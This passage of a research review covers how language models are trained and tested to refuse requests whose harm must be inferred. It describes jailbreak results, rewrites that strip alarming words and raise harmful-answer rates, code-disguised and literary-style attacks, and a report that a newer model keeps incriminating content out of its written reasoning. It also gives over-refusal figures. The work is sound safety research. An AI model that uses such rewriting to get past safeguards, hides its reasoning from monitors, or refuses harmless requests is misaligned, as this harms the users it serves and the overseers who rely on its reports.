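General caution could explain all of STAR-1's improvement on inferred harm. Its over-refusal figure implies that the model began refusing about 35% of the harmless XSTest requests it used to answer. If it had also begun refusing a random 35% of the inferred-harm requests it used to carry out, its safety ratio would have risen from 34.2% to about 57%, slightly above its actual ratio. The same calculation for SafePATH gives about 61%, well below the 82% it reached, so SafePATH probably did make the model more selective. The calculation is rough because XSTest requests contain alarming words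 that many split requests lack. Harmless split requests would have been a better comparison.

SafePATH's success is surprising because its opening phrase contains no rules or facts. The phrase works much like the reminder in Fu and colleagues' system-prompt experiment, except that the model learns to write the reminder itself. Its success fits the earlier evidence that models often have the necessary knowledge but don't check what they have inferred.

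The phrase can also reappear later in the reasoning, although training put it only at the start. In an 8-billion-parameter model, Jeung and colleagues found that it appeared 0.22 times per maths problem, 1.71 times per openly harmful request, and more than eight times per prompt from one jailbreak method. This repetition could help with inferred harm, where the danger may emerge only partway through the reasoning, but it isn't possible to tell from the safety ratios whether the phrase reappeared with the split requests.

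The training data may explain much of the over-refusal. The 1,000 STAR-1 examples all start from harmful instructions, and Jeung and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model only on safety prompts, so neither version was trained to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. Zhang and colleagues trained the same original model on 1,000 safety examples plus 100 harmless XSTest requests, and it refused only 6.7% of the XSTest requests they had held back. That rate would probably be higher on other tests, because the extra training examples also came from XSTest.

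The original model is small, and its 72% refusal rate on requests that state the harm shows that its safety training was weak. A larger model that already refuses nearly all such requests may gain less from either method.

### Rewarding a safe answer

OpenAI's safe-completion training judges the answer's safety instead of rewarding a correct guess about the user's intent. Yuan and colleagues extended the first stage of deliberative alignment to teach limited answers as well as full answers and refusals. The main change came in reinforcement learning, where each answer receives the reward

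*r* = *h* × *s*

Here *s* is the answer's safety, from 0 for a serious violation of OpenAI's rules to 1 for none, and *h* is its helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. An answer can get a high *h* by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative. The reward is the product of the two scores, so it is zero for a completely unsafe answer, however helpful, and low for a safe but useless refusal.

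The satay request shows how the reward depends on what the judge notices. The scores here are invented:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Reward if the judge sees the danger | Reward if the judge misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full recipe | 1.0 | 1.0 × 0 = 0 | 1.0 × 1 = 1.0 |
| A flat refusal | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| A warning and a sauce without peanuts | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

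A judge that sees the danger rewards the best answer most. One that misses it trains the model to give the recipe.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They were especially interested in dual-use requests, which look legitimate but could help someone do harm if answered in enough detail. They trained two versions of a model that differed only in safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and somewhat more helpful. GPT-5 was nine percentage points safer than o3 on these requests, but the two models also differed in many other ways.

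The two versions in the controlled comparison were about equally safe on 620 prompts related to biological risk, but the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. When GPT-5 gave an unsafe answer to one of these prompts, a grader rated the harm moderate or high in 14.7% of cases, compared with 42.7% for o3. On a separate sample about illicit behaviour, human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's rules rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other version's. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

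Dual-use requests overlap with requests whose harm must be inferred, because the user doesn't state a harmful purpose. But a dual-use request usually names the sensitive information, so the model doesn't have to piece it together from scattered facts. These results are encouraging for technical questions but provide little evidence about requests like the satay one.

### Does judging the answer avoid the inference?

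When a model assembles a harmful procedure from pieces, its answer contains the whole procedure, so a judge can recognise the danger without repeating the inference. The same may be true when a request uses an alias and the answer gives the familiar name.

A satay recipe looks ordinary even when it would endanger the colleague, so the judge, like the model, has to connect it with the adrenaline pen. This is somewhat easier for the judge because the answer lists peanuts and OpenAI specifically instructs it to assess safety. According to Yuan and colleagues, the judge scores the user's prompt together with the final answer, so its input could include the remark about the pen if the prompt contains the earlier messages.

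Human judges can also miss inferred harm. Shan and colleagues compared their automatic evaluator with existing human labels on 6,202 answers from a public safety dataset. The evaluator found a risk in 1,275 answers that people had labelled safe. Independent reviewers checked 255 of these and agreed with the evaluator on 93.3%. Training a model on the original labels would have rewarded it for many of those answers.

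Developers can also train the judge to recognise more harmful requests. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) trains safety classifiers on human-written descriptions of users' intent, and finds that this improves classification across several training methods. That could help when a user conceals a harmful purpose, but in the satay example the user only wants to make lunch for a colleague, so even a perfect description of intent would not reveal the danger.

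Someone also has to choose the training requests. Yuan and colleagues apply the reward to safety-related prompts and assume that each comes with a safety category, such as illicit wrongdoing or privacy, which determines the scoring rules. A satay request might never enter this set because nothing in its wording suggests a category, so whoever chooses the requests has to do part of the inference before training begins.

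After training, the model answers users without the judge, so it needs to learn during training to infer the danger itself. Judging its answers can reinforce that inference more strongly, but only for requests where the judge detects the danger.

Fu and colleagues' results for newer OpenAI models are compatible with some benefit from safe-completions. The average safety ratio across the inferred forms and text lengths was 20% for GPT-4.1, 61% for GPT-5.1 and 78% for GPT-5.2. But Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 73%, and the OpenAI models differ in much more than their safety training, so we can't tell from these figures how much safe-completions contributed.

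OpenAI changed its written policy along with the training. Yuan and colleagues explain that the test under the old policy on illicit behaviour was whether the user sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The test is now whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, for example by giving a procedure or solving a practical problem. The model should still refuse if the user states a wish to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable. This policy covers help with wrongdoing, so an accidental poisoning would have to come under another rule. OpenAI's later system card for GPT-6 Astra does cover danger that emerges from the wider conversation.

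### Connecting recognition to refusal

Since models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, a model can register harm without refusing. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to activate both signals together. It measures each signal by how closely the model's hidden state points in the corresponding direction, *p*(harm) or *p*(refusal). For a harmful request, the training minimises

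*L* = max(0, *m* − *p*(harm)) + max(0, *m* − *p*(refusal))

For a harmful request, the loss reaches zero only when both signals are at least as strong as a chosen margin, *m*. For a harmless request, the training pushes both signals down to zero or below. The same training covers the first 32 tokens of the answer, because a model may detect harm only once it starts writing. Two more loss terms train the model to refuse harmful requests in words and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

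Chua and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of jailbreak:

| | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success of the four attacks | 43.0% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 13.3% |
| Success of requests disguised as code | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 10.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 2.6% |

The models became much harder to jailbreak and also refused fewer harmless requests. Few methods in this comparison did both. RepBend, an alternative, lowered the average attack success on Qwen2.5-7B to 1.9%, but made the model refuse every harmless request in both over-refusal tests.

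The exception was requests disguised as program code, which hardly activated either signal. The size of each training adjustment depends on how much of the signal is already present, so the method had almost nothing to strengthen. *HARC* acknowledges that the method can only amplify recognition the model already has. The paper suggests including such disguises when calculating the two directions, but leaves a systematic study to later work.

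This limit would matter a great deal for inferred harm. In most of GPT-oss-20b's failures at low reasoning effort, its reasoning showed no recognition of harm. If the model refused every time its reasoning recognised harm, the share of safe responses would rise only from 7% to about 27% at low effort, and from 76% to 87% at high effort. These estimates assume that the written reasoning shows everything the model recognises, which may not be true. If the model also has an internal harm signal that it doesn't put into words, this kind of training could use that signal to prevent more failures.

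The part of the training that covers the answer could help when the model writes out a danger it missed in the request. If the request was split, the harmful procedure may become plain in the first few sentences of the answer. A satay recipe might still look harmless after 32 tokens, and even the word "peanuts" helps only if the model connects it with the pen. *HARC* did not test split requests or cases like the satay recipe.

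Adding a standard form of preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, cut the success rate of code disguises on the Llama model to 6%, but it also raised over-refusal on a second test from 8% to 20%. On the Qwen model, the combination did worse on average than the new method alone.

Other methods try to help models recognise harm they would otherwise miss, but only in a narrow field. SafeMol trained classifiers on known hazardous molecules, and the repair method from the ChemIDBench study trained models to connect a drug's notation with facts they had learned under its common name. Neither offers a general way to recognise when everyday facts combine into something dangerous.

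### Training on reasons without a stock refusal

Training models to refuse with a stock apology may encourage them to react to a request's words instead of its meaning. To test this, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split refusals into two parts, a sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and the explanation after it. They trained four small models on the same 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary instructions, but varied the form of the refusals.

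These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Form of the refusals in training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Harmless OKTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence and reason | 2% and 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Stock sentence only | 3% and 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Reason only | 2% and 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 4% and 5% | 80% | 72% |

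The pairs of figures for harmful requests come from AdvBench and another public set, MaliciousInstruct. OKTest, like XSTest, contains harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Removing the stock sentence made the model much more willing to answer harmless requests, though harmful answers rose slightly on one test. Reasons that named the requested act worked better than general statements about "such a request". On four sets of jailbreak-style requests, models trained on reasons alone were about as safe as models trained on the full refusals.

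Kim and Kim also found that the repeated wording was part of the problem. When they put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, the model answered only 44% of the harmless XSTest requests, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. In another experiment, they added the stock refusal only to training examples containing a particular word, such as "shoot". The model then refused more harmless requests containing that word, while its behaviour on other requests changed little.

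All of these tests used openly harmful requests or harmless ones with alarming words. They show that a model can learn to rely less on wording, which is necessary for recognizing inferred harm but not sufficient. A reason that names the danger, such as peanuts in the sauce, might teach a model more about a satay request than an apology would. But Kim and Kim didn't test whether training on such reasons helps a model find a danger that the wording doesn't reveal.

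### Rules for risks in professional settings

MENTOR, from Shan and colleagues, was built to handle implied harm and tested on it. A system surrounding the model learns new rules while the model's weights stay fixed, so this isn't training in the usual sense. The evaluation uses 3,000 questions about education, finance and management, half in Chinese and half in English. Half of the questions were available for developing rules, and the other half, which covered different scenarios and risks, were used for testing.

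For each question, the system searches a collection of rules written by experts and rules learned from earlier corrections. The rules have to be specific. A general principle about fair competition may not help a model recognise the problem with coordinating prices "to ensure market stability", whereas a rule against price-fixing between competitors links the request to the harm.

The model answers using the relevant rules, and an evaluator scores the answer from 1 to 5. The evaluator considers who might be affected, what might happen next, and which laws or professional duties apply. If the score is below 5, the evaluator explains the problem and the model revises its answer. During development, the system turns successful revisions into new rules for later questions. With open models, it can also apply a rule by adjusting the model's hidden states, using the average difference between examples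 that follow the rule and examples that break it.

Across 14 models, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 57.8% to 11.6% with the rules, and to 4.4% with up to two revisions. Without either, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 83.4% of these questions, compared with 3.8% of AdvBench requests, which are explicitly harmful and were scored the same way.

The evaluator that decided which answers needed revision also produced these scores, so the system could have learned its preferences. Shan and colleagues therefore had two other models score saved answers from three of the tested models. Using a general safety standard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated 72.3% of the answers unsafe before the rules and 8.7% after them, and GLM-5.2's ratings were similar. People who compared 900 pairs of answers judged the final version safer in 86% of them. The improvement is therefore unlikely to reflect only the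 original evaluator's preferences.

Scores on ordinary education and finance tasks fell by about 1%, so the rules did little damage to routine work. These tasks don't measure whether the system can tell a dangerous question from its matched harmless version, which would be a harder test of over-refusal.

Shan and colleagues also tested three methods that do change a model's weights. One of them, Representation Rerouting, trains a model to divert its internal representations of harmful content. These are the average shares of unsafe answers for Llama-3.1-8B:

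| Defence | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1% |
| ReFAT | 36.5% |
| Triplet | 30.3% |
| Representation Rerouting | 27.3% |
| MENTOR, with up to two revisions | 13.1% |

Safety training can thus carry over substantially to implied harm, but even the best of the three trained versions answered more than a quarter of the questions unsafely. MENTOR also has an advantage in this comparison because it can check an answer and try again, while a trained model normally answers once.

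MENTOR's rules depend on experts who know what tends to go wrong in a profession. A school or a bank can list its common dangers, but the dangers in everyday conversation are much more varied. The system also has to find the right rule before the model can use it. For the satay request, a rule about hidden allergens would help only if the search included the adrenaline pen mentioned several messages earlier.

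## How should refusal of inferred harm be tested?

The best-known safety tests are poor measures of whether a model would notice the danger in the satay request. Most requests in AdvBench and HarmBench are explicitly harmful, so a model can do well without inferring anything. Both tests also contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. OpenAI now reports results on harder conversations based on real use because its models had nearly reached the top scores on its older standard tests.

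### Alarming words and near-duplicates

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, examined the language of AdvBench and HarmBench and found that many of the most frequent words and phrases make the harm obvious. Some, such as "steal", are alarming in any context, while others, such as "without getting caught", consist of ordinary words but reveal a bad purpose in context. Golchin and Wetter argue that people with harmful aims rarely write so openly, because such language easily triggers a refusal.

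Many of the requests are also near-copies of each other. Golchin and Wetter represented the meaning of each request as a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-copy. At the looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench had less duplication, with 16% of its requests affected at 0.85.

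Near-duplicate requests make a score look more certain than it is. A model that refuses one request will probably refuse its near-copies too, so they add little evidence. When Golchin and Wetter merged AdvBench requests with a similarity above 0.9, only 207 remained. Fu and colleagues treated their 100 AdvBench requests as independent when they calculated confidence intervals, so those intervals are probably too narrow.

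To test the effect of alarming words, Golchin and Wetter had a language model rewrite the requests without them while trying to preserve the intent. These are the average shares of harmful answers from ten models:

| Source of the requests | Number | Original wording | Without alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.5% | 88.1% |

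Every model gave far more harmful answers after the rewriting. On AdvBench, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0 to 81% for GPT-4o and from 2 to 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Looser scoring can't explain the increase, because an answer to a rewritten request counted only if it was practical as well as unsafe. However, GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers. The three datasets also contain no harmless requests, so the results don't show whether models could tell the rewritten requests from harmless ones in the same style.

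### Removing a word and adding a hop

Removing an alarming word from a request is different from adding a hop, although many tests do both at once. Four versions of the lunch request show the difference:

| | Nothing to infer | One hop |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming words | Peanut noodles for a colleague who could die from eating peanuts | Satay for a colleague who could die from eating peanuts |
| No alarming words | Peanut noodles for a colleague with a peanut allergy | Satay for a colleague with a peanut allergy |

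The prompts in each column differ only in wording, and those in each row differ only in whether the model has to connect satay with peanuts. A model that reacts to words like "die" might do well on the whole top row and badly on the bottom one. A model that doesn't make the connection might do well only in the left column.

Golchin and Wetter's rewriting removes alarming words, leaves some of the intent for the reader to infer, and changes the setting of the request. Any of these changes could have caused the rise in harmful answers, so we can't tell from their results how much an inference step matters. Fu and colleagues come closer to isolating inference because they keep the harmful objective the same and vary how the model has to piece it together. But splitting a request also breaks up its alarming phrases, and some splits leave more hints of danger than others.

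*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* varied harm and alarming words separately, and the small model it tested refused every harmful request that had no alarming words. This suggests that wording alone may not explain the large effect in Golchin and Wetter's tests, though one small model is limited evidence. The study also trained a harm detector on the model's internal states, using AdvBench requests and ordinary instructions. The detector gave AdvBench requests an average harm score of 0.97 out of 1, but unsafe XSTest requests only 0.49. A harm detector can therefore look almost perfect on AdvBench and still give uncertain scores to harmful requests that are worded differently.

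Test writers also need to know which words to avoid. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measures how strongly individual words trigger refusal. Test writers could use these measurements to check that the wording of two versions of a request is equally likely to trigger refusal.

### Choosing the requests

Shan and colleagues turn their definition of implied risk into rules for choosing MENTOR's requests. A request must not directly ask for harm, but an expert must be able to identify a concrete risk from the context and explain why it is there. The request must also be realistic and understandable, and a safe response must do more than comply. The researchers exclude requests that contain sensitive terms without a risky context, depend entirely on an annotator's speculation, or combine too many unrelated risks to have one main label. The satay request would meet these criteria. The rule about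 safe responses is especially useful because the test's writers must decide what a good answer looks like before they see any model's answers.

Shan and colleagues also keep translations and paraphrases of a request in the same half of their data, so a system can't learn a rule from one version and get credit for applying it to another.

These rules make it likely that a request carries a risk that must be inferred, but they don't show why a model fails on it. To show why, a test also needs several comparisons, which other published designs supply.

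One control is a version of the request that states the same harm outright. For example, a request for satay noodles for someone with a peanut allergy can be paired with a request for peanut noodles for the same person. If the model gives both recipes, failure to infer that satay contains peanuts isn't the main problem.

Ideally, the stated version would also contain the same facts as the inferred one, because models may process harmful material that a user supplies even when they would refuse to produce it themselves. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models harmful texts with ordinary tasks, such as translating or summarising them. On average, the models produced harmful answers for 51% of the texts they were asked to translate. This tendency may account for part of the gap that Fu and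 colleagues found.

Testers can also compare a harmful request with a matched harmless version, which shows whether a model responds to the danger or just becomes cautious whenever someone mentions an adrenaline pen.

The test should also check that the model knows each fact it needs to infer the harm. A tester could ask in one conversation what satay sauce contains, and in another why people carry adrenaline pens. These conversations have to be separate from the main test because the questions would give the danger away. The questions should also use the same names as the main test, since the ChemIDBench results show that a model can know a fact about a drug when given its common name but not when given its chemical notation.

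The tester can then compare results on the items where the model knows all the facts:

inference gap = P(safe response | harm stated) − P(safe response | harm inferred)

Yang and colleagues' measure of composability follows the same idea.

A tester who reports results by number of hops has to keep everything else as similar as possible. A two-hop version of the satay request usually contains more information than a one-hop version, so a model might score lower on it only because the request is longer. Adding an irrelevant fact to the one-hop version, such as where the colleague sits, would make the two equally long.

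### Telling refusal from confusion

If a model misunderstands the satay request and gives advice on setting the table, its answer is safe only by accident, but a safety ratio still counts it as a success.

Searching for refusal phrases can miss harmful answers because, as Chu and colleagues point out, a model may apologise, write "but" or "however", and then give a harmful answer anyway. They had two people label 600 answers and compared automatic detectors with these labels. Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 matched the labels about 80% of the time, so even a dedicated classifier can make too many mistakes to measure small differences between models.

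*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) uses more informative labels, which separate harmful help that acknowledges the harm from harmful help that doesn't. It also has one label for refusals or safe redirections, one for meaningless repetition, and one for uncertain cases. The last two count as neither refusal nor harmful help. The labels describe only what the answer acknowledges, so a model could recognise the harm internally and still get the label for not acknowledging it.

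Under these labels, an answer that gives harmful help counts as harmful even if it also includes a warning. But a warning is sometimes all a careless user needs, so designers of inferred-harm tests have to decide for each item whether a warning is enough.

### Scoring the reasoning

A model's written reasoning can show where it went wrong. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 reasoning models on 1,128 harmful requests, balanced across six categories and three levels of severity. GPT-4o divided each model's reasoning into short segments and labelled them by function, such as inferring the user's intent, pointing out a violation, turning to a safer approach, or giving harmful content.

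These labels feed into ten measures. Risk density is the share of the reasoning, in tokens, that contains harmful content. Defence density is the share that points out a violation or turns to a safer approach. Intention awareness records whether the model infers the user's intent before turning to a safer approach. Other measures cover how dangerous and usable the final answer is.

Scoring recognition of harm separately from refusal can reveal a model that recognises harm but complies. In SafeRBench, the largest DeepSeek-R1 model showed intention awareness in 67% of cases, but 85% of its answers contained no explicit refusal. Some of those answers may still have been safe, so SafeRBench also scores their content.

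Labels from 35 human annotators matched GPT-4o's segment labels 89% of the time. This supports using the segments, but the summary scores are less convincing. One of them, the safety awareness score, gives credit for longer and denser responses. It also includes a measure called trajectory coherence:

coherence = 1 − |σ(*R*) − σ(*L* − 1.5)|

*R* is the risk in the reasoning, with later segments weighted more heavily. *L* is the answer's risk from 0 to 3, and σ squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1. If the reasoning has *T* segments and segment *t* has risk *sₜ*, then

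*R* = Σ (*t*/*T*) × *sₜ*

A harmful segment has a risk of 1, and a turn to a safer approach has a risk of −0.8. Suppose a model starts with a harmful segment, turns to a safer approach, and gives a safe answer. Then *R* = 0.5 × 1 + 1 × (−0.8) = −0.3, and the coherence is 0.76. If another model reverses the two segments and gives the most dangerous kind of answer, *R* is 0.6 and the coherence is 0.83. The dangerous model gets more credit on this part of the safety awareness score because its answer matches its reasoning more closely, so the separate measures are more useful than the total.

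SafeRBench sorts requests by category and severity, not by how much the model has to infer, so it doesn't measure refusal of inferred harm. Its method of scoring the model's reasoning could still help locate failures on requests whose harm must be inferred, if the reasoning is available and informative. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Scoring the reasoning may therefore miss more failures in newer models.

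### Which tests meet which need

The table shows which of these comparisons each test's main results provide:

| Test | Same harm stated outright | Matched harmless version | Check of each fact | Results by hops | Refusal separated from confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| *The Dual-use Dilemma in LLMs* | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
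| SoSBench | No | No | No | No | No |
| MSSBench | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| MSTS | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| MENTOR | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| DecompBench | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| SafeRBench | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Fu and colleagues' harmless versions are rated "partly" because the study measured how well models understood them but not how often models refused them. These versions also show that the models could assemble similar pieces, though not that they had learned each fact. The inferred forms differ in their number of pieces as well as in the kind of reasoning they require. *The Dual-use Dilemma in LLMs* compares requests that give a compound's name with requests that give its notation, which adds one step, but doesn't check whether models recognised the notation. MSSBench and MENTOR give credit for recognising the danger or declining, but their main results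 don't count confused answers separately.

No test in the table meets all five needs, and none fully checks whether the model knows each fact. Such checks are standard in studies of latent reasoning, but those studies mostly use harmless trivia and don't measure refusal. Adding the checks to refusal tests would be laborious but wouldn't require a new technique.

### Caution and discernment

A model that refuses more harmful requests may have become better at recognising them, or it may have become more willing to refuse anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates these two explanations. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. Then

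*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(90%) is 1.28 and *z*(10%) is −1.28. A higher *d*′ means that the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests better. A lower *c*, called the criterion, means that it refuses more readily. Consider two invented models:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | *d*′ | *c* |
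|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Model B | 98% | 30.5% | 2.56 | −0.77 |

A test with only harmful requests would rank B above A. But B is only more cautious, and no more discerning.

*d*′ is hard to interpret unless the harmless requests match the harmful ones. In Fu and colleagues' figures for SafePATH, training lowers *d*′ from about 1.7 to 1.1 if we treat the safety ratio on inferred requests as *H* and over-refusal on XSTest as *F*. This suggests that the model became less selective, whereas the simpler calculation based on the share of newly refused requests suggested that it became more selective. The results differ because the methods make different assumptions about how caution spreads across requests. Without matched harmless requests, neither method can show which result is right.

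*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied signal detection to 13 models. The study kept the users' requests the same and varied the system prompt across eight kinds of instruction, such as to answer directly, refuse unsafe requests or ask for clarification. Each kind had a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version that also told the model what to do when unsure.

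The kind of instruction affected caution (*c*) much more than discernment (*d*′). It explained about 29% of the variation in *c* not explained by other factors, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in *d*′. All 13 models refused more readily when told to refuse unsafe requests than when told to answer directly, and the average *c* fell from 0.55 to 0.30. For a model with a *d*′ of 2.4, that shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. More explicit instructions also lowered *c*, from 0.51 to 0.36, but had no reliable effect on *d*′.

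The results for the newest models are less certain. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28 to 30 different requests, compared with 850 for the other ten models. A person who checked 105 answers from these three models agreed with the automatic labels only 69% of the time, and most disagreements were about answers that offered safe help. The *d*′ calculation counted such answers as non-refusals, so a model that warned about the peanuts and suggested another sauce would get no credit for noticing the danger.

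The requests also came from HarmBench and XSTest, where the model usually has little to infer. A system prompt might improve discernment more when a model has the necessary facts but doesn't consider what they imply together, as Fu and colleagues' reminder seems to have done for GPT-4.1.

Training and model updates can change a model's discernment (*d*′), its criterion, or both. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) found that training four models to imitate copies of themselves with altered internal states shifted the criterion without significantly changing discernment. Training on correct labels improved discernment and also shifted the criterion. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested agents on tasks they should carry out and tasks where they should hold back. GPT-5.5 had a *d*′ of 1.78, compared with 1.37 for GPT-5.4. A newer DeepSeek model was hardly more discerning than its predecessor (1.32 compared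 with 1.27) but was more inclined to act.

### When harm is rare

Even a discerning model can make mostly wrong refusals if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and a model refuses 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. It refuses 9 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so the share of refusals that are right is

9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

If the same model were tested on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, about 99% of its refusals would be right.

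For half of its refusals to be right at the hypothetical rate of harm, the model could wrongly refuse only 9 of the 99,990 harmless requests, or about 0.009%. A test with a few hundred harmless items can't measure such a low rate. Even if the model made no wrong refusals, the tester would need about 33,000 harmless requests to be 95% confident that its true rate of wrong refusals was below 0.009%.

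A test should use two sets of harmless requests. The first contains closely matched harmless versions of the harmful requests. These are deliberately difficult and show whether the model can recognize details that determine the danger, such as whether an allergy is to peanuts or shellfish. The second is a large sample of ordinary requests, which shows how often the model would wrongly refuse users. The false refusal rate on the first set probably overstates the rate in everyday use, where few requests look nearly as dangerous.

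The type of response matters as well as the rate. If the model adds a line about peanuts instead of refusing, about 1,000 people read an unnecessary sentence and 9 get a useful warning. That may be worthwhile if the allergy is severe. Refusing to help 1,000 people would be much harder to justify.

### What developers and outside evaluators report

Developers have begun to report tests of inferred harm, but not in a form that allows most of these comparisons. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports significant gains on all its sets of conversations with implicit signs of self-harm or violence. OpenAI also ran these conversations with a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from separate conversations. OpenAI has described a case in ChatGPT where a request looks harmless unless it is read together with an earlier conversation. Testing with and without the safeguard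 can show how much the added context helps.

The system card doesn't describe matched harmless versions of these conversations or break down results by how much inference each one required. Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on harmful requests and more helpful on legitimate ones, which extra caution alone can't explain. But OpenAI reports that result for its wider tests, so it doesn't show that Astra is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones when the danger is implicit.

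OpenAI also built its main set of challenging prompts around cases that existing models handled poorly. This makes the tests harder, but it can favour a new model. If an older model failed on some prompts partly by chance, a new one of equal ability would do better on them because it makes different mistakes. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than previous models did. Timing matters for inferred harm because a warning comes too late once the model has supplied the last piece the user needs. Overall, though, Anthropic found Sonnet 5 about as safe as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

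Outside evaluators have tested more models but have mostly varied the wording. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on harmful requests from a publicly available safety test, both in their original form and rewritten in five literary or scholarly styles. The models gave harmful answers to 3.8% of the original requests and to 37% to 65% of the restyled ones, depending on the style. Anthropic's models did best, giving harmful answers to 17% of the restyled requests, while the rate exceeded 65% for models from several other companies.

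These results confirm that a low failure rate on plainly worded requests can be misleading. But besides changing the style, the restyling gives the model an unfamiliar task and sometimes scatters the meaning through the text. A model could therefore do badly on this test even if it reliably noticed the peanuts in a plainly worded satay request. Galisai and colleagues also don't report results by number of hops.
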